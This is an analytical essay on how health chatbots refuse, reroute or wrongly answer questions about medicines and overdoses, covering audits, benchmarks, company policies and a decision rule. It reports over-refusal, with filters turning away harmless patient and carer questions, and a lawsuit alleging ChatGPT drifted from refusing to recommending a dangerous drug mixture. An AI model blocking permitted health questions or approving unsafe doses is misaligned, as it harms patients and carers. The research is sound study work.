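Lawsuits over violence give AI companies a reason to make their chatbots more cautious. Patients, carers and clinicians are among those who lose out when a cautious chatbot won't answer their questions. Researchers have begun to measure how often chatbots decline, and the rates they report range from zero to nearly half, partly because they counted different things.

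### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

If a parent asks whether a child who has swallowed some tablets needs to go to hospital, a chatbot may refuse, leaving the parent with nothing useful. A filter may flag the question and send it to another model (a fallback), which may still give a good answer. The chatbot may start to answer and then stop, perhaps after explaining that most such accidents are harmless but before listing the exceptions. Or it may answer in full and add a disclaimer, such as that it isn't a doctor.

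Of the four responses (a refusal, a fallback, a disclaimer and a cut-off answer), the cut-off answer could be the most dangerous, because the parent may act on the reassuring half. A researcher who counted only refusals would miss it. But counting all four as failures would be too harsh, since parents who got a fallback or a disclaimer may have learned everything they needed.

A fallback can still give the user a worse answer, because the second model may be weaker. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of tasks called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those that its safeguards diverted to an older model. The diverted tasks may have been harder, however.

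Refusals can also be partial. *MedRiskEval* (2025) labels partial refusals separately. *OR-Bench* (2024), an over-refusal test with 80,000 prompts, calls refusal "a false binary" because a reply can leave out the harmful part and still help. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure such replies to borderline health questions. It calls them "safe completion", meaning general guidance that leaves out anything a person could use to do harm.

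### The audit of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that sent flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later Anthropic suspended access because of a US export-control order. Before the suspension, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested the model for *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*. They entered 500 questions by hand, each once in a new chat. The questions were the first 500 in alphabetical order from HealthSearchQA, a public set of 3,173 health questions of the kind people type into search engines.

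Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to the fallback model before writing anything. It began to answer another 21 but stopped partway, and it fully answered the remaining 236 (47.2%). The share it rerouted varied widely by subject and question type.

| Questions about | Rerouted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 | 89% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68% |
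| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Prognosis or severity (any subject) | 101 of 160 | 63% |
| Definitions (any subject) | 137 of 276 | 50% |
| Diagnosis or treatment (any subject) | 1 of 55 | 2% |

Particular words seemed to set off the filter. It caught all ten questions containing "spread" and 47 of the 54 containing "cured". It rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, while Fable 5 fully answered the same question about high blood pressure. But the wording of these questions varied with their subject, so Adiniaev and colleagues couldn't tell whether the words or the subject set off the filter.

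Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the same questions (19%). This is closer to a refusal rate than Fable 5's 48.6% is, because Gemini told the user that it wouldn't answer instead of passing the question on. The two systems also turned away mostly different questions. If their decisions had been unrelated, about 46 questions would have been turned away by both, but only 25 were. Gemini answered the other 218 of the 243 questions that Fable 5 had rerouted. With so little agreement, it is hard to believe that both companies had correctly identified the risky questions.

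### What the audit leaves open

Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record Opus 4.8's answers to the questions that reached it, so they reported no refusal rate for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 may have answered nearly all of the 243 questions well, in which case users lost very little. Anyone who cites the audit as showing that Fable 5 refused half of all health questions has misread it.

The audit is also weak evidence about medicines. The questions closest to one about a dose were the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. The filter rerouted only one of them (1.8%; 95% interval, 0.3% to 9.6%), which asked how to tell whether shortness of breath is serious. The filter targeted biology and chemistry because of the risk of mass-casualty weapons, so the audit shows a side effect of that precaution, not how Anthropic treats questions that might help someone poison a relative.

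Other weaknesses matter less. The sample had too many questions about prognosis because it was taken in alphabetical order, but reweighting it to match the full set only moved the rate to between 47.5% and 48.8%. Nobody independently judged whether every question was harmless, and 73 involved emergencies, reproduction, children or mental health. A model can also respond differently to the same question on another day.

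At the launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is consistent with the 48.6%, because the company counted sessions on every subject. If one session in 20 concerned health and the filter triggered in half of those, health would add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic also reported very low rates of over-refusal in the model's system card, but those rates cover what the model itself declined in areas such as user wellbeing, not fallbacks, which happen before the model replies. A patient asking about cancer could therefore easily have triggered the filter.

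### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic blocked so many harmless questions deliberately. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which mainly concerns cybersecurity, explains that the company sets its filters to catch some requests it knows are probably benign, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The model returned on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity filter, so repeating the audit then would have tested a different system.

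The larger change for patients came on 7 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It then retrained the filter on rewritten rules that describe harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the same reduction for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

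An 85% cut would lower the audit's 48.6% to about 7%, but the actual drop may be different because Anthropic's tests covered a different mix of questions, and an average can hide a subject that hardly improved. Toxicology may well be such a subject, since Anthropic still lists it among those that trigger a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. The company describes the remaining restrictions mostly in terms of professional research, so it is unclear how the filter treats a question from a parent whose child has swallowed something.

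### Refusal rates in other tests

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on directing a robot that looks after patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. The models that refused more harmless instructions were no better at rejecting harmful ones.

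At the other extreme, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes models answering medical questions based on false evidence. An AI grader checked 1,600 of the answers and found no refusals, even for potentially hazardous questions. A manual check of 100 cases supported its judgments. The false evidence often misled the models. The lack of refusals was a bad sign here, because a model that noticed the false evidence should have objected.

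Neither test used questions from patients or carers about medicines. People who use drugs are a harder case, because they may need to know about dangers that a cautious chatbot might avoid discussing. Harm reduction means helping them avoid injury and death whether or not they stop using drugs. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models provide harm reduction information, which was largely unexplored.

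If a chatbot declines a question, the user may not have a good alternative. According to Wang's doctoral thesis, *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, stigma and criminal penalties drive drug users away from formal care and towards online forums, where a slow reply can be fatal. But a chatbot that answers isn't necessarily safe. A doctor interviewed for Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* warns that answers can sound compassionate and well informed while containing critical errors. The article also describes ChatGPT mirroring one user's tone for hours while he was intoxicated or planning to be.

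Some developers deliberately block questions about doses. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources. Ordinary software screens each question before it reaches the language model and blocks requests for doses, prescriptions or lethal amounts, because a wrong number is the most harmful thing the system could produce. The screen made no mistakes on 21 test questions, but a screen that was wrong about one time in eight would still have roughly a 6% chance of a perfect score.

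"No mistakes" also means only that the screen applied its rule correctly. The rule covers sedatives and other controlled drugs, so the screen would block a palliative-care nurse checking a dose for a dying patient. That may be sensible for a small model that often gets numbers wrong, provided the nurse has a reference book at hand.

### When the chatbot answers and is wrong

The developers of Aletheia have good reason to worry about numbers. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, about two common painkillers. The correct answer was yes, no, or that the question left out something essential, such as the time of the last dose. The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while always answering no would have scored 49.6%.

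The models differed much more in how often they approved a dose that the label prohibits, with rates from 14.0% to 60.5%. In one case, a model approved a dose because it was within the daily limit, but missed that it exceeded the limit for a single dose.

| Model | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
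| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, told to check carefully | 30.9% | 0% | 95.2% |

The first three models have almost the same overall score, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses as either of the others. The last row shows GPT-5.4-mini after the researchers told it to check the dose, the timing and any missing details. It stopped approving prohibited doses, largely because it decided that it couldn't tell whether they were safe. It would rank as the safest model in the test if only dangerous approvals counted, but it got only about 31 of the 188 questions with a definite answer right, which made it nearly useless to someone who needed to know whether they could take a dose.

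All eight models answered more accurately when given the facts from the label, but six became worse at noticing when a question lacked essential information. Having these facts evidently did not ensure that a model could apply them to a particular person, which a chatbot is supposed to do better than a label. Most of the models were small or old, so the strongest chatbots of late 2026 may make fewer mistakes.

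Chatbots make larger errors in harder cases. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots to recommend antibiotic doses for three seriously ill patients with kidney failure. Six investigators put each case to every chatbot between July and September 2025. On average, 63% of the recommendations agreed with the researchers' reading of the medical literature. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 94%, and Gemini scored 28%.

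The answers also changed when the same person asked again. For the same case, ChatGPT's highest recommended daily dose was on average more than five times its lowest. A single correct answer is therefore less reassuring, since the next user might get a different one. Claude sometimes declined to recommend a dose, and the researchers scored a missing answer as disagreement with the literature. That is reasonable for measuring how often a doctor gets the right number, but it counts a refusal as just as bad as a dangerous dose.

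Professional training doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) had six pharmacists look for prescribing errors in 40 invented cases. The pharmacists found 61% of the errors with a chatbot's help and 46% without it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. But their accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43% when they used the chatbot. These figures are rough because there were so few pharmacists, but they suggest that a chatbot can help pharmacists find errors overall and still make them worse at finding dosing errors.

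Wrong answers can also lead to poisonings that nobody intended. In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described a man who accidentally poisoned himself with a substitute for table salt after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what the chatbot had told him.

### Disclaimers and poison centres

A disclaimer might limit the damage from a wrong answer by prompting the user to check it. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from four models to 227 questions from real patients. They graded each answer on a five-point scale: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if things get worse, explicit advice to seek care, and urgent advice to seek care. They found that 97% of the answers included advice to consult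 a professional, and that this advice was more urgent when the question was more urgent.

In another 2025 study, Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that the share of chatbots' medical answers with an explicit disclaimer had fallen from about 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. This result and the 97% reported by Reis and colleagues can both be right, because telling someone to see a doctor is different from saying that the chatbot isn't one. Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest statement in each answer, so their figure doesn't show how many answers included a plain disclaimer. Hambrick and colleagues instead checked whether each chatbot said it might not be able to answer the question properly, which Claude did every time and ChatGPT never did.

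Advice to see a doctor is also less useful when nearly everyone gets it. Reis and colleagues judged that 77 of the 227 patients could safely start with online advice or self-care, but three of the four models mostly told these patients to see a professional. A patient who gets the same advice about every minor complaint may ignore it when the problem is serious.

For accidental poisonings, the obvious comparison is with poison centres, which are telephone services staffed by specialists. The specialists ask what the person took, how much and when, as well as the person's age and weight, and they can call back to check. In the US, they manage about two-thirds of exposures without sending anyone to a hospital or clinic. A chatbot that sent every user to the emergency department would never miss a serious case, but by that standard most of the visits would be unnecessary.

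A fair test would give chatbots the opening words of real, anonymised calls to a poison centre and score whether they ask for the missing facts before giving advice. The painkiller test suggests that chatbots would do badly at this, since several models rarely noticed missing facts. Researchers should also count how often chatbots give the centre's number, because a refusal that includes the number may help a frightened parent more than a mediocre answer.

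### Scoring both kinds of failure

A low refusal rate benefits users only if the additional answers are good enough to act on. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, score refusals and answers together by plotting how often a system refuses questions it shouldn't answer against how often it answers questions it should, at different levels of filter strictness. Their method carries over to medicines, but their scores don't, because their own system explains research consent forms to volunteers.

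Adding a filter to one system raised the share of inappropriate questions it refused from 94% to 97%, but cut the share of legitimate questions it answered from 86% to 69%. That is three more refusals among 100 inappropriate questions and about six fewer answers among 36 legitimate ones. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does and how common each kind of question is. If a thousand carers ask about a medicine for every person who means harm, even a small rise in refusals of legitimate questions would turn away far more carers than poisoners.

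Tightening the filter on a single model usually involves this trade-off, even though models that refused more weren't any safer in the test of robot attendants. That test compared different models, and a better-made model can do well on both measures.

### People whom the chatbot turns away

None of these audits and benchmarks followed a real user after a refusal, so they can't show how many people find the answer elsewhere and how many give up. Adiniaev and colleagues say they didn't observe what anyone did next.

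The argument that facts are freely available elsewhere applies to carers as well as poisoners. If a refusal barely hinders a poisoner because the figure is on the package leaflet, it also barely hinders a nurse with the same leaflet. Developers can't consistently use the public availability of facts alone to argue that refusals are useless against poisoners but disastrous for carers. Refusals may still affect the two groups differently in practice. A poisoner can usually take days to search, while a parent at three in the morning may have only minutes, and someone who reads poorly may get nothing from a leaflet.

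How a chatbot refuses may matter as much as how often it refuses. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which concerns people with suicidal thoughts, distinguishes refusing to give harmful help from refusing to engage with the person. The distinction also applies to poisons, because a chatbot can withhold a dose and still ask whether anyone has swallowed something. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on the experiences of users and mental health professionals, treats a refusal as one moment in a longer search for help that a badly handled refusal can interrupt. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage. Naming a harm doesn't show how common it is, and distress in a conversation about mental health may be a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot won't discuss a painkiller.

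Researchers could measure how refusals affect users in a trial adapted from the medicine-label experiment suggested above. They would randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that answers the question, one that refuses, or one that refuses but gives the number of a pharmacist or poison centre. They would record how many people find the right answer, how long they take and how many stop looking. If nearly everyone in the second group found the answer within a couple of minutes, refusals would be only a nuisance for most people. If a fifth of that group gave up or settled on a wrong answer, a filter that turned away 50,000 carers would leave about 10,000 without the right information.

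## Rules for answering questions about doses

Many kinds of people ask how much of a medicine is safe, or what happens after an overdose. A nurse may be checking a prescription that looks too high, and a daughter may wonder whether her father has taken his tablets twice. A parent may have found a toddler with an open bottle. People who use drugs ask so that they can avoid a fatal dose, and people at risk of suicide may ask because they want to die. Very occasionally, the person asking means to poison someone else.

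Poison centre data give a rough idea of how common accidents, suicide attempts and deliberate poisonings of other people are. US centres handle about two million exposures a year, of which about three-quarters are unintentional and around two in five involve a child under six. Suicide attempts far outnumber deliberate poisonings of other people. More than 5,000 Americans die by suicide from poisoning in a typical year, while Forsberg and colleagues counted 105 homicidal poisonings in 2022. Chatbots may get a different mix of questions, since someone planning to poison another person is unlikely to phone a poison centre first.

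A chatbot usually can't tell these people apart. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. A nurse and a poisoner who type the same sentence into a new chat will get much the same reply, so a developer has to choose one rule for everyone who might type it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

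OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) are public documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the text around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a good guide, though particular wordings may have changed.

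OpenAI and Anthropic give different weight to whether information is publicly available. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants its model to give neutral facts without detailed instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the danger. This rule is awkward for medicines, because a nurse may need such a calculation. OpenAI explicitly takes availability into account in one narrow case, where the model may translate or summarise restricted material that the user has pasted in, because the user already has it. Anthropic makes availability a general consideration, so Claude should weigh how much its help adds to what is freely available, along with how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be.

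OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree that a user's stated intent can make an otherwise acceptable request one the model should refuse. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who says they want to build one and need to know how much explosive to buy. The formula is in any school textbook, so refusing prevents almost nothing. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. In Anthropic's example, Claude should explain how to reset a bank password, but not to a user who says they want to rob their grandmother's account.

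OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over people who say they are doctors or nurses. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. So a nurse shouldn't have to explain herself, at least for facts the model would give anyone. Anthropic discusses maximum medication doses directly. It lets Claude give more latitude when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but tells Claude to remember that people can pose as doctors to get around its safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* includes claims of authority and suicide risk among the questions the constitution raises.

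Both companies also sell their models to businesses that build products with them, such as a hospital's drug-information service. OpenAI calls these businesses developers and Anthropic calls them operators. Under the 2025 Spec, a developer can switch off the default reminder to see a professional but can't lift the ban on detailed help with causing harm. Anthropic lets an operator tell Claude to trust what users say about their jobs. Claude should still point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions.

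### Partial answers

OpenAI trains its models to give a safe partial answer where they might once have refused. Yuan Yuan and colleagues described the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier models learned to judge the request, answering fully if it looked harmless and refusing if it didn't. The newer training scores the reply instead, and multiplies its helpfulness by its safety:

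$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, for a reward of 0.27. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.10. A reply that explains the danger, leaves out the riskiest detail and says where to get help might score 0.7 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.63. Over many examples, the model becomes more likely to give replies of this kind. Yuan and colleagues found that models trained this way were safer on dual-use questions and more helpful, and that their remaining mistakes were less serious.

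Dose questions are hard for the method because the number may be the whole answer. A nurse has little use for a reply that omits it, but a chatbot that includes it gives the same figure to everyone who asks. A developer can partly avoid this problem by treating the safe limit and the lethal amount as different questions. Someone trying to prevent an overdose needs the limit on the label, the warning signs and a phone number for help. A parent whose child has swallowed something doesn't need to know what amount kills, because the right time to call a poison centre is at much smaller amounts. The lethal amount has some legitimate uses, in toxicology for example, but far fewer than the safe limit.

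### Products for verified clinicians

Another approach is to check who is asking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the US. Applicants need a National Provider Identifier (a registration number for health professionals) and a licence that an outside company can check. The service adds medical search with citations and help with paperwork. OpenAI doesn't promise these users fuller answers about doses.

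Most people who ask about doses wouldn't qualify. The list leaves out registered nurses, who give patients many of their medicines, as well as paramedics, family carers and clinicians in other countries. A hospital can buy ChatGPT for Healthcare, which TechTarget describes as a version for whole organisations, and decide which staff get access. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI also gave developers healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Developers can use these models without a ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace, so anyone may be able to use the resulting apps.

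OpenAI already restricts GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for life scientists, to organisations it has approved and their authorised users. A similar arrangement could work for specialist toxicology.

A licence shows that someone has been trained, but not that they mean well. A quarter of the offenders in Ohm and Seifert's German poisoning cases were medical staff, and the Colorado poisoner James Craig was a dentist. Verifying licences also mostly helps people who already have reference books and colleagues to ask, unlike a daughter looking after her father at home.

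### A decision rule

Anthropic asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and to choose the reply that would be best across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer, and grant others even if most of the people asking mean harm, because little harm could result. We can write this idea as a rule. A chatbot should answer when:

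$$p \cdot u \cdot H < (1-p) \cdot B$$

Here *p* is the share of askers who mean to harm someone, *u* is how much the answer raises the chance that such an asker does so, and *H* is how severe that harm is. *B* is the average benefit of the answer to everyone else. Both *u* and *B* compare the answer with what people would get from their next-best source, so the left side is the expected harm that the answer adds.

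In an invented example, 100 million people each ask a chatbot about a medicine's safe limit. Only deaths count, so *H* is one death. One asker in 100,000, or 1,000 people in all, intends harm. Answering raises each of these people's chance of killing someone by 0.2 percentage points, causing two extra deaths. It also saves one life for every ten million ordinary askers, or ten lives in all. Answering prevents more deaths than it causes, so the chatbot should answer.

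| Invented case | Harmful askers (*p*) | Added chance of harm (*u*) | Extra deaths | Lives saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 10 | Answer |
| More harmful askers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 10 | Withhold |
| Answer more useful for harm | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 20 | 10 | Withhold |
| More harmful askers, less useful answer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | 10 | Answer |

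If the other figures stay the same, the decision reverses when *p* rises above one in 20,000 or when *u* rises above 1%. As long as harmful askers are rare, *p* and *u* affect the decision only through their product, so a tenfold rise in one cancels a tenfold fall in the other.

The rule also supports refusing people who announce a harmful purpose, and this doesn't depend on the idea that answering would endorse that purpose. If someone says they want to poison a relative, *p* is close to 1 and the right side of the inequality is close to zero, so even a tiny *u* is enough reason to withhold the answer.

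Some people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In the starting case, someone who thought it was more than five times as bad would want the chatbot to refuse, even though refusing would lead to eight more deaths than answering. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about what the chatbot should do.

### Adding self-harm

Suicide lies outside the question of violence between people, but a rule about doses can't leave it out, because the same reply reaches someone thinking of suicide. Let *s* be the share of askers at risk, *v* the change in each one's chance of dying because of the answer, and *G* the cost of a death. The rule becomes:

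$$p \cdot u \cdot H + s \cdot v \cdot G < (1-p-s) \cdot B$$

In the starting case, suppose one asker in 1,000, or 100,000 people, is at risk of self-harm, and the answer raises each one's chance of dying by one in 20,000. That adds five deaths to the two from poisonings, for a total of seven, which is still fewer than the ten lives saved. If the added risk were one in 10,000, there would be 12 deaths and the chatbot should withhold the answer. Self-harm can determine whether the chatbot should answer even when its *v* is far smaller than the poisoners' *u*, because many more people are at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share is presumably higher among people who ask about overdoses.

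Unlike the poisoners' term, this one could plausibly be negative if the chatbot replies well, since recognizing distress and offering a crisis line might lower a person's risk. Under the 2025 Spec, models should respond this way when the context strongly suggests danger, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. In OpenAI's example, a user has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy rope. The model should offer support without saying where to buy it.

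### What free availability changes

When an answer is freely available elsewhere, both *u* and *B* are lower. Suppose a chatbot's answer would cause 20 deaths and save 100 lives if there were no other source. If nine-tenths of both groups would find the answer anyway, the chatbot causes two deaths and saves ten lives. Both effects are a tenth as large, but their ratio is the same, so the decision doesn't change.

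Availability changes the decision only when one group is better at using the alternatives. If 99% of poisoners would find the fact elsewhere but only 80% of carers would, answering causes 0.2 deaths and saves 20 lives. If half of the poisoners would give up but 99% of the carers already have a leaflet, answering causes ten deaths and saves one life, and the chatbot should refuse. So someone who argues for answering because the information is public also has to show that refusals obstruct carers more than poisoners. Nobody has measured whether they do. Availability also doesn't lower any part of *u* that comes from encouragement.

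### Choosing among five replies

A chatbot can do more than answer or refuse, and each option suits different people.

| Reply | Helps most | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Nurses and carers who need a figure quickly | People in crisis, and anyone who misreads the figure |
| Answer with safety advice | Parents after an accident, people who use drugs | Potential victims, since a poisoner still gets the figure |
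| Ask for context | People whose safety depends on a missing fact | People in a hurry |
| Verify | Licensed clinicians | Family carers and most nurses |
| Refuse | Possibly someone in a short crisis | Anyone without a good alternative |

When a user asks for a safe dose limit, adding safety advice is usually better than giving the figure alone. A nurse spends a few more seconds reading, but a parent may learn that a poison centre exists. The advice has to be specific, or users may ignore it.

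A chatbot that asks for missing medical details, as a poison centre would, can give a better answer. Asking why the user wants to know works badly, because a poisoner can lie. The question delays honest users and stops only careless poisoners, which is a good practical reason for OpenAI's ban on screening users this way.

A chatbot can decline to say how much of a substance is lethal and still keep talking with the user. On mental health topics, the 2025 Spec tells models never to change the subject or end the conversation.

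### The case for strictness

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. A year later his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that he began using the chatbot in high school, for homework and computer problems. It at first refused to answer when he asked about using drugs safely. His parents allege that by the day he died, it had "actively recommended" a mixture, according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). They also want OpenAI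 to pause ChatGPT Health, its medical feature for consumers, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*. These are allegations, and they concern GPT-4o, the retired model also involved in the Gates suit.

Nobody in this case meant to hurt anyone, so the poisoners' term in the rule does not apply. If the complaint is right, the harm counts against *B*. Answers that are wrong or approve something dangerous harm ordinary askers, and if they are frequent enough, *B* falls below zero. The rule then favours refusal even if no poisoner ever asks. The errors in the painkiller test make this a realistic worry for weak models. It is also a more convincing reason for strictness than fear of poisoners, because we know that chatbots make such errors, while there is little evidence that their answers have enabled poisonings.

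Small obstacles can also save lives when the means remain easy to get. In 1998 the UK limited the pack size of a common painkiller but kept it on sale in every pharmacy. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that deaths from overdoses of it in England and Wales were 43% lower over the following 11 years than expected from earlier trends. Not every study of the change agrees, and limiting pack sizes is different from withholding information. But if the finding is right, some people in a short crisis don't seek an alternative, so *v* may be larger than free availability would suggest.

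Nobody knows *p* or *u*, and *B*, the benefit to carers, is just as uncertain. In the starting case a fivefold error in either *p* or *u* would reverse the decision, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users repeats its mistakes on a huge scale. Advocates of strictness can use this as an argument for refusing, but a developer who refuses because the numbers are uncertain is betting that *B* is small.

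Clinicians reply that their own professions already answer these questions. Pharmacists tell any customer a medicine's dose limit, and poison centres advise callers without asking them to prove who they are. Harm reduction workers tell people who use drugs which risks could kill them. A 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among participants asked about suicide, which supports talking to someone in distress rather than ending the conversation.

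On this view, the refusals that Nelson allegedly received at first were a missed chance to give him the accurate, firm warning he needed, and he kept asking. The reply is persuasive about what a good answer would contain, but it depends on the chatbot being able to give one as reliably as a pharmacist, who can also see the customer, ask a colleague and notice slurred speech. A developer whose model is less reliable than a pharmacist has good reason to make it stricter than a pharmacist would be.

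### One question or the whole conversation

The analysis so far ignores earlier messages in the conversation, which can change *p* a great deal. Suppose that a fifth of people planning a poisoning rage about a relative before they ask about a medicine, compared with one in 100 of everyone else. Such rage is then 20 times as common among poisoners, so *p* rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,000. That is past the threshold where the decision changes, even though the question is the same.

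Even so, 4,999 of every 5,000 people in that position mean no harm, so treating them as suspects would nearly always be wrong. Many will be exhausted carers who need to complain about a difficult parent and to give the tablets correctly. A chatbot could reasonably become more careful about lethal amounts while still giving the limit on the label and asking how things are at home.

Reassuring statements are weaker evidence than alarming ones. Few people falsely say that they hate their husband and want him gone, but anyone can claim to be a nurse. If poisoners make that claim as often as other people do, it doesn't change *p*. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to be more wary of instructions that would unlock a behaviour than of instructions to be careful.

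A harmful plan can also be spread over several messages, each harmless by itself. A question about a medicine's effects, another about a relative's routine and a third about prison sentences would each deserve an answer, but together they suggest a plan. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec adds a subsection on considering context carefully, including how a model should use conversations and memories to judge what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It is unclear how much this will help with ambiguous cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases.

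Under the 2025 Spec, a model shouldn't let its own previous messages change how it interprets the rules, which should prevent it from drifting over a long conversation. The Nelson complaint describes this kind of drift, in a chatbot that went from refusing to recommending. A test that asks one question in a new chat would miss it. The model may also lose evidence from earlier in a long conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, OpenAI shortens it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. A threat made in the first week could be missing when the user asks about tablets in the fifth.

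Memory that carries over between conversations would fix this but could penalise people for old remarks. A woman who wrote in March that she could kill her husband might get a guarded answer in June about their child's fever medicine. If the couple share an account, the chatbot could also attribute her anger to him.
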